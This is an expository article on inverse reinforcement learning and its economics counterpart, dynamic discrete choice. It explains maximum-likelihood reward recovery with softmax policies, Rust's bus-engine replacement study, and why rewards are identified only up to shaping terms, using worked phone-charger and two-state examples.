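# Recovering a reward function by maximum-likelihood fitting of a softmax policy, and why the reward is not identified

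## The problem: from observed choices to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a decision-maker's reward function from a record of situations and the action taken in each. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation. The goal is to find one that explains the recorded behaviour as an attempt to collect reward over time. Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples of observers who see the choices but not the reward, including a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst with a history of coupon redemptions, a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer with recordings of expert drivers.

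Engineers also infer rewards from demonstrations because writing a reward by hand is hard. As Gleave and Toyer point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), even putting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial reward function, while demonstrations are often easy to collect.

The most direct method assumes a formula that turns any reward into behaviour, then picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) call this a standard approach in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

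### A phone and its charger

The setting is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a phone's owner finds it either charged or low each evening, and then either plugs it in or leaves it. The phone's condition is the state, and the owner's choice is the action. The transition probabilities P are as follows. A phone that is plugged in is charged the next evening, a low phone left alone stays low, and a charged phone left alone is equally likely to be charged or low. For any function f of the state, Pf(s,a) denotes the expected value of f at the next state after action a in state s.

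Suppose the reward R(s,a) for plugging in the phone is −1 in either state, because it is a bother. Leaving a charged phone has reward 0, and leaving a low phone has reward −2, because the owner then spends the day with a dying phone. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per day, set here to 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the ordinary planning problem is to find the policy with the highest expected value of R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … For these numbers, the best policy is the common-sense one of leaving a charged phone alone and plugging in a low one.

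In the inverse problem, an observer sees an owner who always takes the best action and wants to recover the reward of −2 for the phone dying. The observer cannot do this, because any number below −0.6 would give the same best policy if the other rewards stayed the same. The phone dying could be a mild annoyance or a catastrophe. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, a greedy policy shows which action has the highest expected value but not how far ahead it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) also describe a degenerate case in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, where a constant reward is consistent with any record because it makes every action optimal.

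People also sometimes forget to plug in a phone when its battery is low. If a reward makes plugging in strictly better, the best policy for that reward leaves the phone unplugged with probability zero, so a single lapse rules out that reward.

### From an entropy bonus to the softmax policy

The usual repair is to suppose that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

expected sum over t of γᵗ [ R(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

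H is the entropy of the choice, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The temperature λ sets how much the bonus counts. Gleave and Toyer use the bonus to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so it does not require the owner to enjoy randomising. With the bonus, any record of actions has positive probability. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the expert's tastes fluctuate in ways the observer cannot see.

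Let V(s) be the most that the expert can expect from state s onwards, bonus included, and let Q(s,a) be the corresponding figure once the expert has settled on action a for now. Then

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γPV(s,a).

At a single state the expert's problem is to choose probabilities qₐ, summing to one, that maximise Σₐ qₐQ(s,a) − λ Σₐ qₐ log qₐ. Setting the derivative to zero makes Q(s,a) − λ log qₐ the same constant for every action, so qₐ is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Normalising, and substituting back to get the value, gives

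V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

The last line is the softmax policy. The equation Q = R + γPV, with V computed from Q as above, is called the soft Bellman equation because it uses the logarithm of a sum where the ordinary Bellman equation uses the maximum of Q. V is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

With λ = 1, the phone example has the solution V(charged) = 0.294 and V(low) = −0.646. The rest follows:

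| State | Action | R | γPV | Q | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charged | plug in | −1 | 0.147 | −0.853 | 0.32 |
| charged | leave | 0 | −0.088 | −0.088 | 0.68 |
| low | plug in | −1 | 0.147 | −0.853 | 0.81 |
| low | leave | −2 | −0.323 | −2.323 | 0.19 |

We can check one step by hand for an evening when the battery is low. Plugging in is worth −1 + 0.5 × 0.294 = −0.853, and leaving the phone is worth −2 + 0.5 × (−0.646) = −2.323. Their exponentials are 0.426 and 0.098, which sum to 0.524. The logarithm of 0.524 is −0.646, which matches the V(low) used in the calculation. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 81% for plugging in and 19% for leaving the phone.

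The size of the margin between two actions now affects how often the owner chooses each one. If a day with a dying phone has reward −3 instead of −2, the owner plugs in a low phone 93% of the time instead of 81%, so an observer who knows the other rewards can tell the two owners apart. The strength of this effect depends on the temperature. The Q values that give 81% here would give 99.7% at λ = 0.25 and only 57% at λ = 5. As λ goes to zero, the owner approaches a perfect maximiser, whose reward is hard to learn from its choices.

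Observed choices cannot determine λ separately from the overall size of the rewards, because doubling both R and λ doubles Q and V and leaves π unchanged. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore follow the common practice of setting λ to 1 and measuring rewards in units of λ.

### The likelihood and what it measures

Suppose the record holds N pairs of a state sₙ and an action aₙ. The average log-likelihood of a policy π is

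(1/N) Σₙ log π(aₙ|sₙ),

which is higher when π gives more probability to what the expert actually did. The full probability of the record also contains the transition probabilities, but these do not depend on the reward, so they drop out of the comparison.

Write π_E for the expert's true policy. As the record grows, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value over the states that the expert visits, and that value splits into two pieces:

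−E[log π(a|s)] = E[ KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)) ] + E[ H(π_E(·|s)) ].

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σₐ π_E(a|s) log(π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)), which measures how badly π describes choices drawn from π_E. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The entropy term does not depend on π, so with unlimited data, maximising the likelihood means minimising the divergence, and the best possible policy is the expert's own. This result applies only to states that the expert reaches.

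Suppose, for example, that the owner found the phone low on ten evenings and plugged it in on eight. A policy that plugs in 80% of the time has the highest possible average log-likelihood, −0.5004. The policy in the table, at 81%, scores −0.5010, and a coin toss scores −0.6931. These two fall short of the maximum by 0.0006 and 0.1927, which are their divergences from the observed frequencies. Ten evenings are too few to distinguish 80% from 81%, so on a short record quite different rewards may have nearly the same likelihood.

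The policy can be fitted directly to the state-action pairs without a reward, which is called behavioural cloning. In a problem with few states, this amounts to counting how often the expert took each action in each state. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a version that minimises the average of −log π(a|s), which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. If the expert's policy is among |Π| candidates and the record contains n separate trajectories, then with probability 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the gap between two distributions) between the cloned and the real trajectories is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) stresses that this bound does not grow with the length of the trajectories.

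### The objective with a reward inside it

Reward recovery by maximum likelihood keeps the same score but allows only policies that come from a reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which they call a natural approach before taking a different one themselves:

R̂ = argmax over R in 𝓡 of (1/N) Σₙ log π_R(aₙ|sₙ) − Ω(R).

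Here 𝓡 is the class of rewards considered, which might be all functions of state and action, weighted sums of a few features, or the outputs of a neural network. π_R is the softmax policy that is optimal for R. The penalty Ω(R) lowers the score of rewards that the analyst considers implausible, for instance because they are large or jagged. Belomestny and colleagues say it is meant to ensure that the reward is identifiable and to encourage smoothness or sparsity. The zero-divergence result applies to the likelihood without the penalty. A penalty whose weight does not shrink as N grows can pull the fitted policy away from the expert's.

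The likelihood depends on R only through the policy π_R. Two rewards with the same softmax policy therefore have the same likelihood on every possible record, so the data cannot distinguish between them. For any reward, many others give the same policy.

There is also no formula that gives π_R directly from R, because V depends on Q, and Q depends on V at the next state. For each candidate R, we have to solve a fixed-point problem to find the Q that satisfies the soft Bellman equation everywhere at once. Kang proves that one pass of computing V from Q, then Q from R and V, multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution and repeated passes converge to it. In the phone example, starting from V = 0 everywhere, the first pass gives 0.313 and −0.687 for the two states and the second gives 0.294 and −0.642, already close to the solution.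 With γ = 0.99, the guaranteed reduction is only 1% per pass.

Because of the fixed point, the reward in one state also affects choices in other states. Changing the reward for leaving a low phone unplugged from −2 to −3 raises the chance of plugging in on charged evenings too, from 31.8% to 32.4%, because having a low phone tomorrow is now worse. An analyst therefore cannot fit the reward one state at a time, the way one could fit the entries of a cloned policy.

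*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) writes the same dependence as a constraint: maximise the likelihood over rewards and continuation values together, subject to the soft Bellman equation. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, treat the estimation as a two-level problem, with the choice of reward at the upper level and the expert's planning problem at the lower. Implemented literally, this requires solving a complete planning problem for every trial reward. Zeng and colleagues consider that manageable when a table can hold all the states, but a serious burden in high-dimensional problems. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still describes the nested loop as computationally demanding. It finds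 that variants that reduce the computation, by improving the policy only one or a few steps between reward updates, remain a source of computational burden and instability.

### Three uses for a recovered reward

Cloning finds the expert's policy without recovering a reward, so recovering R is worth the extra work only if we can use R for something else. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given purpose if any two rewards that would have produced the same data also lead to the same result for that purpose.

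Imitating the expert in the same environment passes the test, since rewards with the same softmax policy lead to the same imitation. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that preferences inferred for imitation need not match the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as they help the learning. The exact reward is also unnecessary for ranking other policies by how well they would serve the expert, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all rewards that maximise the unpenalised likelihood give the same differences in value between policies.

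Predicting behaviour after a change is more demanding. Suppose the owner buys a phone with a better battery, which stays charged overnight with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Solving the soft Bellman equation again with the old rewards and the new transition probabilities lowers the predicted chance of plugging in a charged phone from 32% to 28%. A cloned policy doesn't take the transition probabilities into account, so it still predicts 32%. A wrong reward may predict no better, even if it fitted the choices made with the old battery perfectly. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which argued that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a model of the old rules predicts poorly in new ones. Zeng and colleagues likewise say that predicting the best policy under different dynamics requires accurate rewards.

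Learning what the expert values is the most demanding goal, because the reward is itself the answer. Skalse and Abate hold that for this purpose the inferred preferences must capture the agent's real intentions as faithfully as possible. Besides a good fit to the recorded choices, this requires an assumed link between reward and behaviour that is close to the truth, and a way to single out one reward from all those that fit. Only then could an observer conclude that this owner minds a dying phone twice as much as having to plug it in.

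## Economists fit the likelihood and find what it leaves open, 1987 to 2002

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists had a working form of the method by 1987. In their standard example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used a single expert's decisions about when to replace bus engines to infer the costs behind them. The expert, Harold Zurcher, ran maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. He supplied maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with a monthly odometer reading and a repair diary for each bus. Rust's main analysis uses the 104 newest buses, which give 8,156 monthly observations.

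The state x is the mileage since the last engine replacement, which Rust divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine or replaces it, and the rewards are

R(x, keep) = −c(x),

R(x, replace) = −RC − c(0).

Here c(x) is the monthly cost of running a bus at mileage x, and RC is the cost of a replacement. The running cost includes maintenance, fuel, insurance, and the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down with passengers on it. Lost goodwill doesn't appear in the company's accounts, which is one reason to infer the cost from behaviour. The transition probabilities are estimated directly from the odometer readings. In a given month, one of the newer buses stayed in its mileage interval with probability 0.30, moved up one interval with probability 0.69, and moved up two with probability 0.01. A replacement resets the mileage to zero.

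Zurcher replaced some engines at about 82,000 miles and others at about 387,000, so he was not following a fixed mileage threshold, which would be the best policy if only mileage mattered to him. Rust rejects adding a random error to the threshold rule as inconsistent, because the analyst would then assume both that Zurcher plans optimally and that he departs from his plan at random. Rust supposes instead that Zurcher saw things that the records omit, such as a failed component, which makes keeping the engine less attractive that month, or a full workshop, which makes replacing it less attractive. The reward for each action therefore includes its own monthly shock. Zurcher sees the shocks and takes the best action, while the analyst knows only their distribution.

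### The nested fixed point

If the shocks have a suitable distribution, Zurcher's choices follow the softmax policy, and the analyst can fit RC and the parameters of c by maximum likelihood. Rust's method, called the nested fixed-point algorithm, has two loops. For each trial value of the parameters, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation over the 90 mileage intervals. The outer loop uses the solution to compute the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions, then adjusts the parameters to increase that likelihood.

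Rust set the monthly discount factor to 0.9999. At that value, a pass of the simple iteration described earlier is only guaranteed to shrink the error by 0.01%, so Rust used Newton's method in the inner loop. It needed two iterations, which took about a minute on an IBM PC. One evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives took about four minutes in all. But each Newton step solves a system of linear equations, and the work grows with the cube of the number of states, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In 2012 the economists Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd proposed dropping the inner loop and searching over parameters and Q values together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint, and reported large gains in speed. Rawat and Rust attribute those gains to a slow inner loop in the comparison, and say the two methods are about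 equally fast when the inner loop uses Newton's method.

For the 67 newest buses, Rust estimated that RC is 11.7 and that the monthly running cost rises by 0.0048 for every 5,000 miles, with a standard error of more than a third of that figure. These estimates are in units of λ. Rust could convert them to dollars because Zurcher had told him that replacing one of these engines cost $9,499 on average. That makes one unit worth about $810, so the running cost rises by about $3.91 a month for every 5,000 miles (Rust prints $3.75). For the 37 buses bought in 1975, the rise is about $1.70.

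Engines for the newer buses cost about 25% more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles sooner on average than engines in the older buses. According to the estimates, he did so because he expected the newer buses' operating costs to rise more than twice as fast.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead by refitting the model with a discount factor of zero. The short-sighted model fit worse, with a p-value of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in how the data were processed and got somewhat different estimates but essentially the same p-values.

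This evidence of foresight depends on assuming that c(x) is linear. Under that assumption, the log-likelihood of the choices for the newer buses is −132.389 with foresight and −134.747 without. With a cubic cost function, the two figures are nearly equal, at −131.063 and −131.177. When Rust let c take any value in each of the 90 intervals, both figures were −110.832. A completely flexible cost function can reproduce the observed replacement frequencies at any discount factor, so the choices then carry no information about whether Zurcher looked ahead.

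Converted to dollars in the same way, the short-sighted estimates imply that the monthly running cost of a newer bus rises by about $126 for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine, compared with about $235 more in the far-sighted model. Rust considered such a steep rise implausible, based on outside knowledge.

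Rust also relied on Zurcher's own judgment to help choose between cost functions. Few buses ran beyond 300,000 miles without a new engine, so cost functions that fit about equally well imply very different behaviour there. The monthly chance of replacement starts to fall after 350,000 miles with a quadratic cost, but climbs sharply with a cubic one. Rust showed Zurcher the alternatives and asked which best described his practice. Zurcher picked the curves from the linear and square-root cost functions, where the monthly chance levels off at 7% or 8%.

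### Random shocks in place of an entropy bonus

Rust's Zurcher always takes the best action given what he sees, whereas the expert in the previous section earns a bonus for randomising. Both follow the same softmax policy if the shocks have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail.

To see why, set λ = 1 and give each action an independent shock ε(a), with

Pr(ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x−c)),

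where the constant c ≈ 0.577 makes the average shock zero. The expert takes the action with the largest total Q(s,a) + ε(a). Write Z for Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)). Since the shocks are independent, the probability that every total is below x is a product over actions, and the exponents add up:

Πₐ exp(−e^(Q(s,a)−x−c)) = exp(−Z e^(−x−c)).

This is the original Gumbel distribution moved to the right by log Z. The best total therefore has an average of log Z, which is exactly the soft value V(s). For the probability that action a wins, we multiply the density of its total at x by the probability that all the other totals are below x, and integrate:

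π(a|s) = ∫ e^(Q(s,a)−x−c) exp(−Z e^(−x−c)) dx = exp(Q(s,a)) / Z.

This is the softmax policy. For other temperatures, we multiply the shocks by λ.

In this account, the entropy bonus corresponds to the average shock to the action the expert chooses. Kang shows that the winning total averages V(s) whichever action wins. When the expert takes action a, the shock to a therefore averages V(s) − Q(s,a), which equals −log π(a|s). Averaging this over all actions, weighted by how often the expert takes each one, gives the entropy H. For instance, the phone's owner leaves a low phone unplugged on 19% of evenings. In Rust's account, something makes leaving it unusually convenient on those evenings, worth 1.68 units on average. On the other 81% of evenings, the shock to plugging in averages 0.21. The overall average is 0.48 units an evening, which is the entropy of the owner's choice.

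Kang concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts. Economists prefer theirs because it explains the randomness. Rawat and Rust do not see why people should care about the entropy of their own decisions.

The shock account makes the strong assumption that this month's shocks are independent of last month's once we know the mileage. A hidden fault that makes the same bus troublesome for a year would violate it. Without the assumption, V would depend on past shocks as well as mileage, and the inner loop would be much harder to solve. Rust tested the assumption by checking whether last month's decision helps predict this month's. He found no strong evidence against independence for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but he rejected it for the newer buses (p = 0.004), perhaps because they differ from one another in lasting ways.

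### From choice probabilities to differences in Q

The nested algorithm goes from a trial reward to a policy and compares the policy with the data. In 1993 the economists V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller started from the other end. Taking logarithms of the softmax policy for two actions a and b in the same state and subtracting gives

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b),

because V(s) is the same for both and cancels. Choice frequencies therefore reveal how much better one action is than another without any dynamic programming. The phone's owner leaves a charged phone alone 68% of the time and plugs it in 32% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is about 0.76, which agrees with the gap between the two Q values in the earlier table.

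Hotz and Miller used this inversion to avoid solving the planning problem again for each trial reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For Zurcher, the features would be the bus's mileage and whether he replaces the engine this month. If the expert's observed policy is optimal, Q(s,a) is the sum of the features' expected discounted totals under that policy, with the same weights, plus a term for the future shocks. The analyst can compute these totals once, from estimated choice and transition probabilities, by solving a few systems of linear equations. Fitting the weights is then about as easy as fitting an ordinary logistic regression.

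Noise in the estimated choice probabilities carries over into the weights, so the shortcut is less precise than the nested algorithm. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this loss of precision by using the fitted weights to update the choice probabilities and then fitting again. Rawat and Rust note that if these rounds converge, they give the same estimate as the nested algorithm would for the same likelihood.

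With unlimited data, the inversion recovers every difference in Q between actions in the same state. But adding the same number to all the Q values in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the data do not determine how good one state is compared with another.

### All the rewards that fit

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, built on Hotz and Miller's work and derived exactly how far the choices fall short of identifying the model. Cao and colleagues later put the result in a closed form. Suppose the policy π gives every action a positive probability, and we know P, γ and λ. The compatible rewards, meaning all those whose softmax policy is exactly π, are

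R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γPf(s,a),

where f can be any function of the state. The machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had studied the added term f − γPf in 1999 under the name of reward shaping.

The proof has two directions. First, suppose π is the softmax policy for some reward R. Then λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q = R + γPV by the soft Bellman equation. Substituting for Q and rearranging gives R = λ log π + V − γPV, which has the required form with f = V.

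Now take any f and define R by the formula. We try V = f as a solution of the soft Bellman equation. It gives

Q = R + γPf = λ log π + f,

and the soft value of this Q is

λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = f(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = f(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. The guess therefore reproduces itself. Since the soft Bellman equation has only one solution, f really is the value function for this reward, and the softmax policy is exp((Q − f)/λ) = π. This completes the proof.

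The proof also shows that f is the soft value of each state to the expert, and that the observed choices do not constrain it. An analyst can assign each state any value, however high or low, and the formula gives rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal with those values.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, the values of f in each state. Different functions f always give different rewards. If f and g gave the same reward, their difference h would satisfy h = γPh for every action. The largest absolute value of h would then be at most γ times itself, so h would be zero because γ < 1. Zurcher's problem has 90 mileage intervals and two actions, which gives 180 rewards and 90 independent observable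 probabilities, so the remaining 90 numbers have to be fixed by assumption.

One of these free numbers is harmless. If f is the same constant in every state, it adds the same amount to every reward, which does not affect behaviour in any environment where the process never ends. The other free numbers change how rewards compare across states and actions.

The simplest compatible reward has f = 0, so that R = λ log π. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator, because an analyst who knows the policy can write it down immediately. Every state then has a value of zero, so looking ahead makes no difference. This explains the tie in Rust's likelihoods. For every discount factor and every policy that gives each action a positive probability, some reward fits the policy perfectly. Without restrictions on the reward, the observed policy therefore cannot refute the hypothesis that the expert is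 a softmax planner, or show how far ahead the expert looks.

### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and an expert who can either stay in the current state or move to the other. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. We observe that the expert stays 80% of the time when in A and 50% when in B. There are four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities, so two numbers, f(A) and f(B), are free.

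With f = 0, each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. In A, the rewards are −0.22 for staying and −1.61 for moving, and in B they are −0.69 for both actions. Under these rewards, the expert usually stays in A because staying is more pleasant.

Now let f(A) = 4 and f(B) = 0. The formula gives

R(A, stay) = −0.22 + 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.78,

R(A, move) = −1.61 + 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.39,

R(B, stay) = −0.69 + 0 − 0.5 × 0 = −0.69,

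R(B, move) = −0.69 + 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2.69.

In A, the immediate reward is now higher for moving than for staying. The expert still stays 80% of the time because being in A next period is also valuable. Adding the discounted future value gives Q(A, stay) = 1.78 + 2 = 3.78 and Q(A, move) = 2.39. The gap is 1.39, the logarithm of 4, so the odds of staying are 4 to 1.

The data therefore cannot determine even which action the expert enjoys more in A. Suppose the environment changes so that both actions in A lead to B. The future is then the same either way, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice in A. An analyst using the first reward predicts that the expert will still choose "stay" 80% of the time, while an analyst using the second, which assigns 1.78 to "stay" and 2.39 to the other action, predicts 35%.

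In the new environment, the log-odds of staying are 1.39 − 0.5 × (f(A) − f(B)). By varying the gap between f(A) and f(B), an analyst can obtain any probability of staying strictly between 0 and 1, using a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly.

### Anchor actions

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by choosing an anchor action a_s in each state s and assuming that they know its reward, which they typically set to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues give the example of an outside option, such as not buying anything, whose reward an analyst might reasonably set to zero.

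One known reward per state is exactly enough to fix one free number per state. Setting R(s, a_s) = 0 in the formula for compatible rewards, with f = V, gives

V(s) = −λ log π(a_s|s) + γPV(s, a_s).

This equation is linear in V because the policy is already known, whereas the soft Bellman equation is nonlinear because it contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. There is one equation and one unknown for each state, and the system has exactly one solution for the same reason the soft Bellman equation does. The solution is the discounted sum of −λ log π(a_s|s) along the path that the process would follow if the expert always took the anchor action. Once V is known, Q = V + λ log π gives the Q values, and R = Q − γPV gives every remaining reward.

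In the example, suppose the analyst sets the reward for staying to zero in both states. Staying in A leads back to A, so V(A) = 0.22 + 0.5V(A), which gives V(A) = 0.45. In the same way, V(B) = 0.69 + 0.5V(B) gives V(B) = 1.39. If the analyst sets the reward for moving to zero instead, the two equations are linked:

V(A) = 1.61 + 0.5V(B),

V(B) = 0.69 + 0.5V(A).

Their solution is V(A) = 2.61 and V(B) = 2.00. The table lists the resulting rewards. All four rows give exactly the same policy in the original environment.

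| Assumption | R(A, stay) | R(A, move) | R(B, stay) | R(B, move) | Predicted chance of staying in A after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 80.0% |
| f(A) = 4, f(B) = 0 | 1.78 | 2.39 | −0.69 | −2.69 | 35.1% |
| staying has reward 0 | 0 | −1.86 | 0 | 0.47 | 86.5% |
| moving has reward 0 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 74.7% |

The two anchors lead to different predictions, even though each looks like a mere convention. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise anchoring by letting the analyst fix any weighted average of the rewards in each state. For example, requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero gives a prediction of 78.2%. Nothing in the data favours any of these figures. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour in the new environment needs grounds for believing that the chosen reward is zero, or at least the same in every state.

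Rust's bus model is a related case, although it does not quite use an anchor action. Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage and that c(0) = 0, and he estimated the replacement cost, RC. Kang instead describes replacement as an anchor action whose payoff is part of the specification and which Rust did not need to estimate.

This is enough, even if c can otherwise take any form. After a replacement, the distribution of next month's mileage is the same whatever the old mileage was, so Pf(x, replace) does not depend on x. Adding f − γPf to the reward would therefore make the cost of replacement vary with mileage unless f is constant. A nonzero constant f would shift R(0, keep) away from zero, so f must be zero. The whole reward is therefore identified for a given discount factor. The assumption is plausible for engines, but it would be wrong if, for example, a badly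 worn engine took longer to remove or had a lower scrap value.

### Which predictions survive a wrong anchor

Economists recover rewards mainly to predict what people would do under conditions nobody has observed, which they call counterfactuals. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that economists cannot learn from past data what a lower one would do. So in 2022 Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues recovered consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. It matters in practice whether such a prediction depends on the anchor, which economists describe in quite different terms.

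Kang calls this assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", since the model can still represent any preferences between actions. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They argue that if it is wrong, the estimated rewards differ from the true ones even though the model fits the choices perfectly, and predictions about a new environment may fail.

Both descriptions are right about the original environment, where every compatible reward gives the same behaviour. For predictions in other environments, Rawat and Rust's warning is the one to heed, and a little algebra shows when it applies. Suppose the true reward is R, the analyst has recovered R + f − γPf, and the transition probabilities change from P to P′. The analyst's reward can be rewritten as

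[R + γ(P′ − P)f] + f − γP′f.

In the new environment, the last two terms do not affect behaviour. The analyst therefore makes the same predictions as someone using the true reward plus an error of γ(P′ − P)f. The error is zero for every state and action whose transitions have not changed. Elsewhere it is γ times the resulting change in the expected value of f.

In the previous section's phone example, the true rewards were −1 for plugging in, 0 for leaving a charged phone unplugged and −2 for leaving a low one unplugged. If an analyst uses plugging in as the anchor and sets its reward to 0, that reward is too high by 1 in both states. Every other recovered reward is then also too high by 1, and all predictions are still correct.

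Another analyst chooses leaving the phone as the anchor, perhaps assuming that doing nothing has zero reward. That assumption is correct for a charged phone but wrong for a low one. Solving the linear equation then gives a reward of −0.33 for plugging in a charged phone and 2.33 for plugging in a low one. The analyst concludes that the owner enjoys plugging in a low phone, when the owner actually dislikes having the phone die.

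The second analyst's rewards reproduce the owner's behaviour with the old battery exactly, but they predict a change in the wrong direction when the battery improves. The chance of plugging in a charged phone falls from 32% to 28% under the true rewards, but rises to 39% under the second analyst's. In that analyst's model, the owner gains when the phone runs low. A better battery makes this less likely, so the owner has less reason to leave the phone unplugged.

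Van der Laan and colleagues show that all compatible rewards give the same answers to some other questions, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. These include what the expert would do after losing some of the available actions, and what effect a change in temperature would have. The answers match because f(s) is added to the Q value of every action in a state, so it cancels when the remaining actions are compared. The same argument applies when a known amount is added to some of the rewards, such as a subsidy whose size is known in the model's units.

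A change that multiplies some of the rewards is less safe. In the two-state example, suppose a policy halves the reward for moving, whatever its value. With f = 0, the reward for moving from A rises from −1.61 to −0.80, but with f(A) = 4 and f(B) = 0, it falls from 2.39 to 1.20, so the two analysts disagree about whether the policy makes moving more attractive.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, develop a general framework for sorting predictions in this way, including predictions about changes in the available actions and non-additive changes in rewards. Their main point is that the data can determine a prediction even when they do not identify the model. In both of their examples, a firm's decisions to enter or leave a market and a model of farmers' land use, the data determine some predictions but not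 others. An economist can therefore check whether a prediction depends on the anchor before defending the anchor.

Rust used his estimates to predict how many replacement engines the bus company would buy at different prices. A price change adds a known amount to one reward, so for a given discount factor the prediction does not depend on f. But the short-sighted and far-sighted models, which use different discount factors, give different demand curves. The curves agree at the price Zurcher faced, where the data are, but the short-sighted model predicts more purchases at low prices and fewer at high ones. Engine prices had varied too little to tell from the records which curve was right.

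Where a prediction does depend on the anchor, the analyst can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, derive the tightest bounds that the data and the stated assumptions allow. In the two-state example, suppose the analyst assumes only that the rewards for staying in A and staying in B differ by at most 1, rather than that they are equal. After the change, the predicted chance of staying in A is between 70% and 95%, instead of exactly 86.5%. Observing the expert in a second environment could narrow this range.

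## Machine learning reaches the same objective, 1998 to 2012

### A perfect expert and the constant reward

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem about a decade after Rust, at first without a probability model. Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. It appealed partly because a reward function is a short description of what an agent wants. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learner can reuse such a description even if its own problem differs slightly from the expert's, for instance by having extra states.

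Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Their expert always takes the best action. In the simplest version the reward depends only on the state, so the actions available in a state differ only in where they lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition from the Bellman equation. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and action a,

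PV(s, π(s)) ≥ PV(s, a),

where V is the value of following π. A constant reward makes V constant, so both sides are equal and the condition holds for every policy in every environment.

For the two states A and B from the previous section, if the expert always stays in A and always moves from B to A, the condition reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B). Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B satisfy it, as do 0 and −1,000, or 5 and 5.

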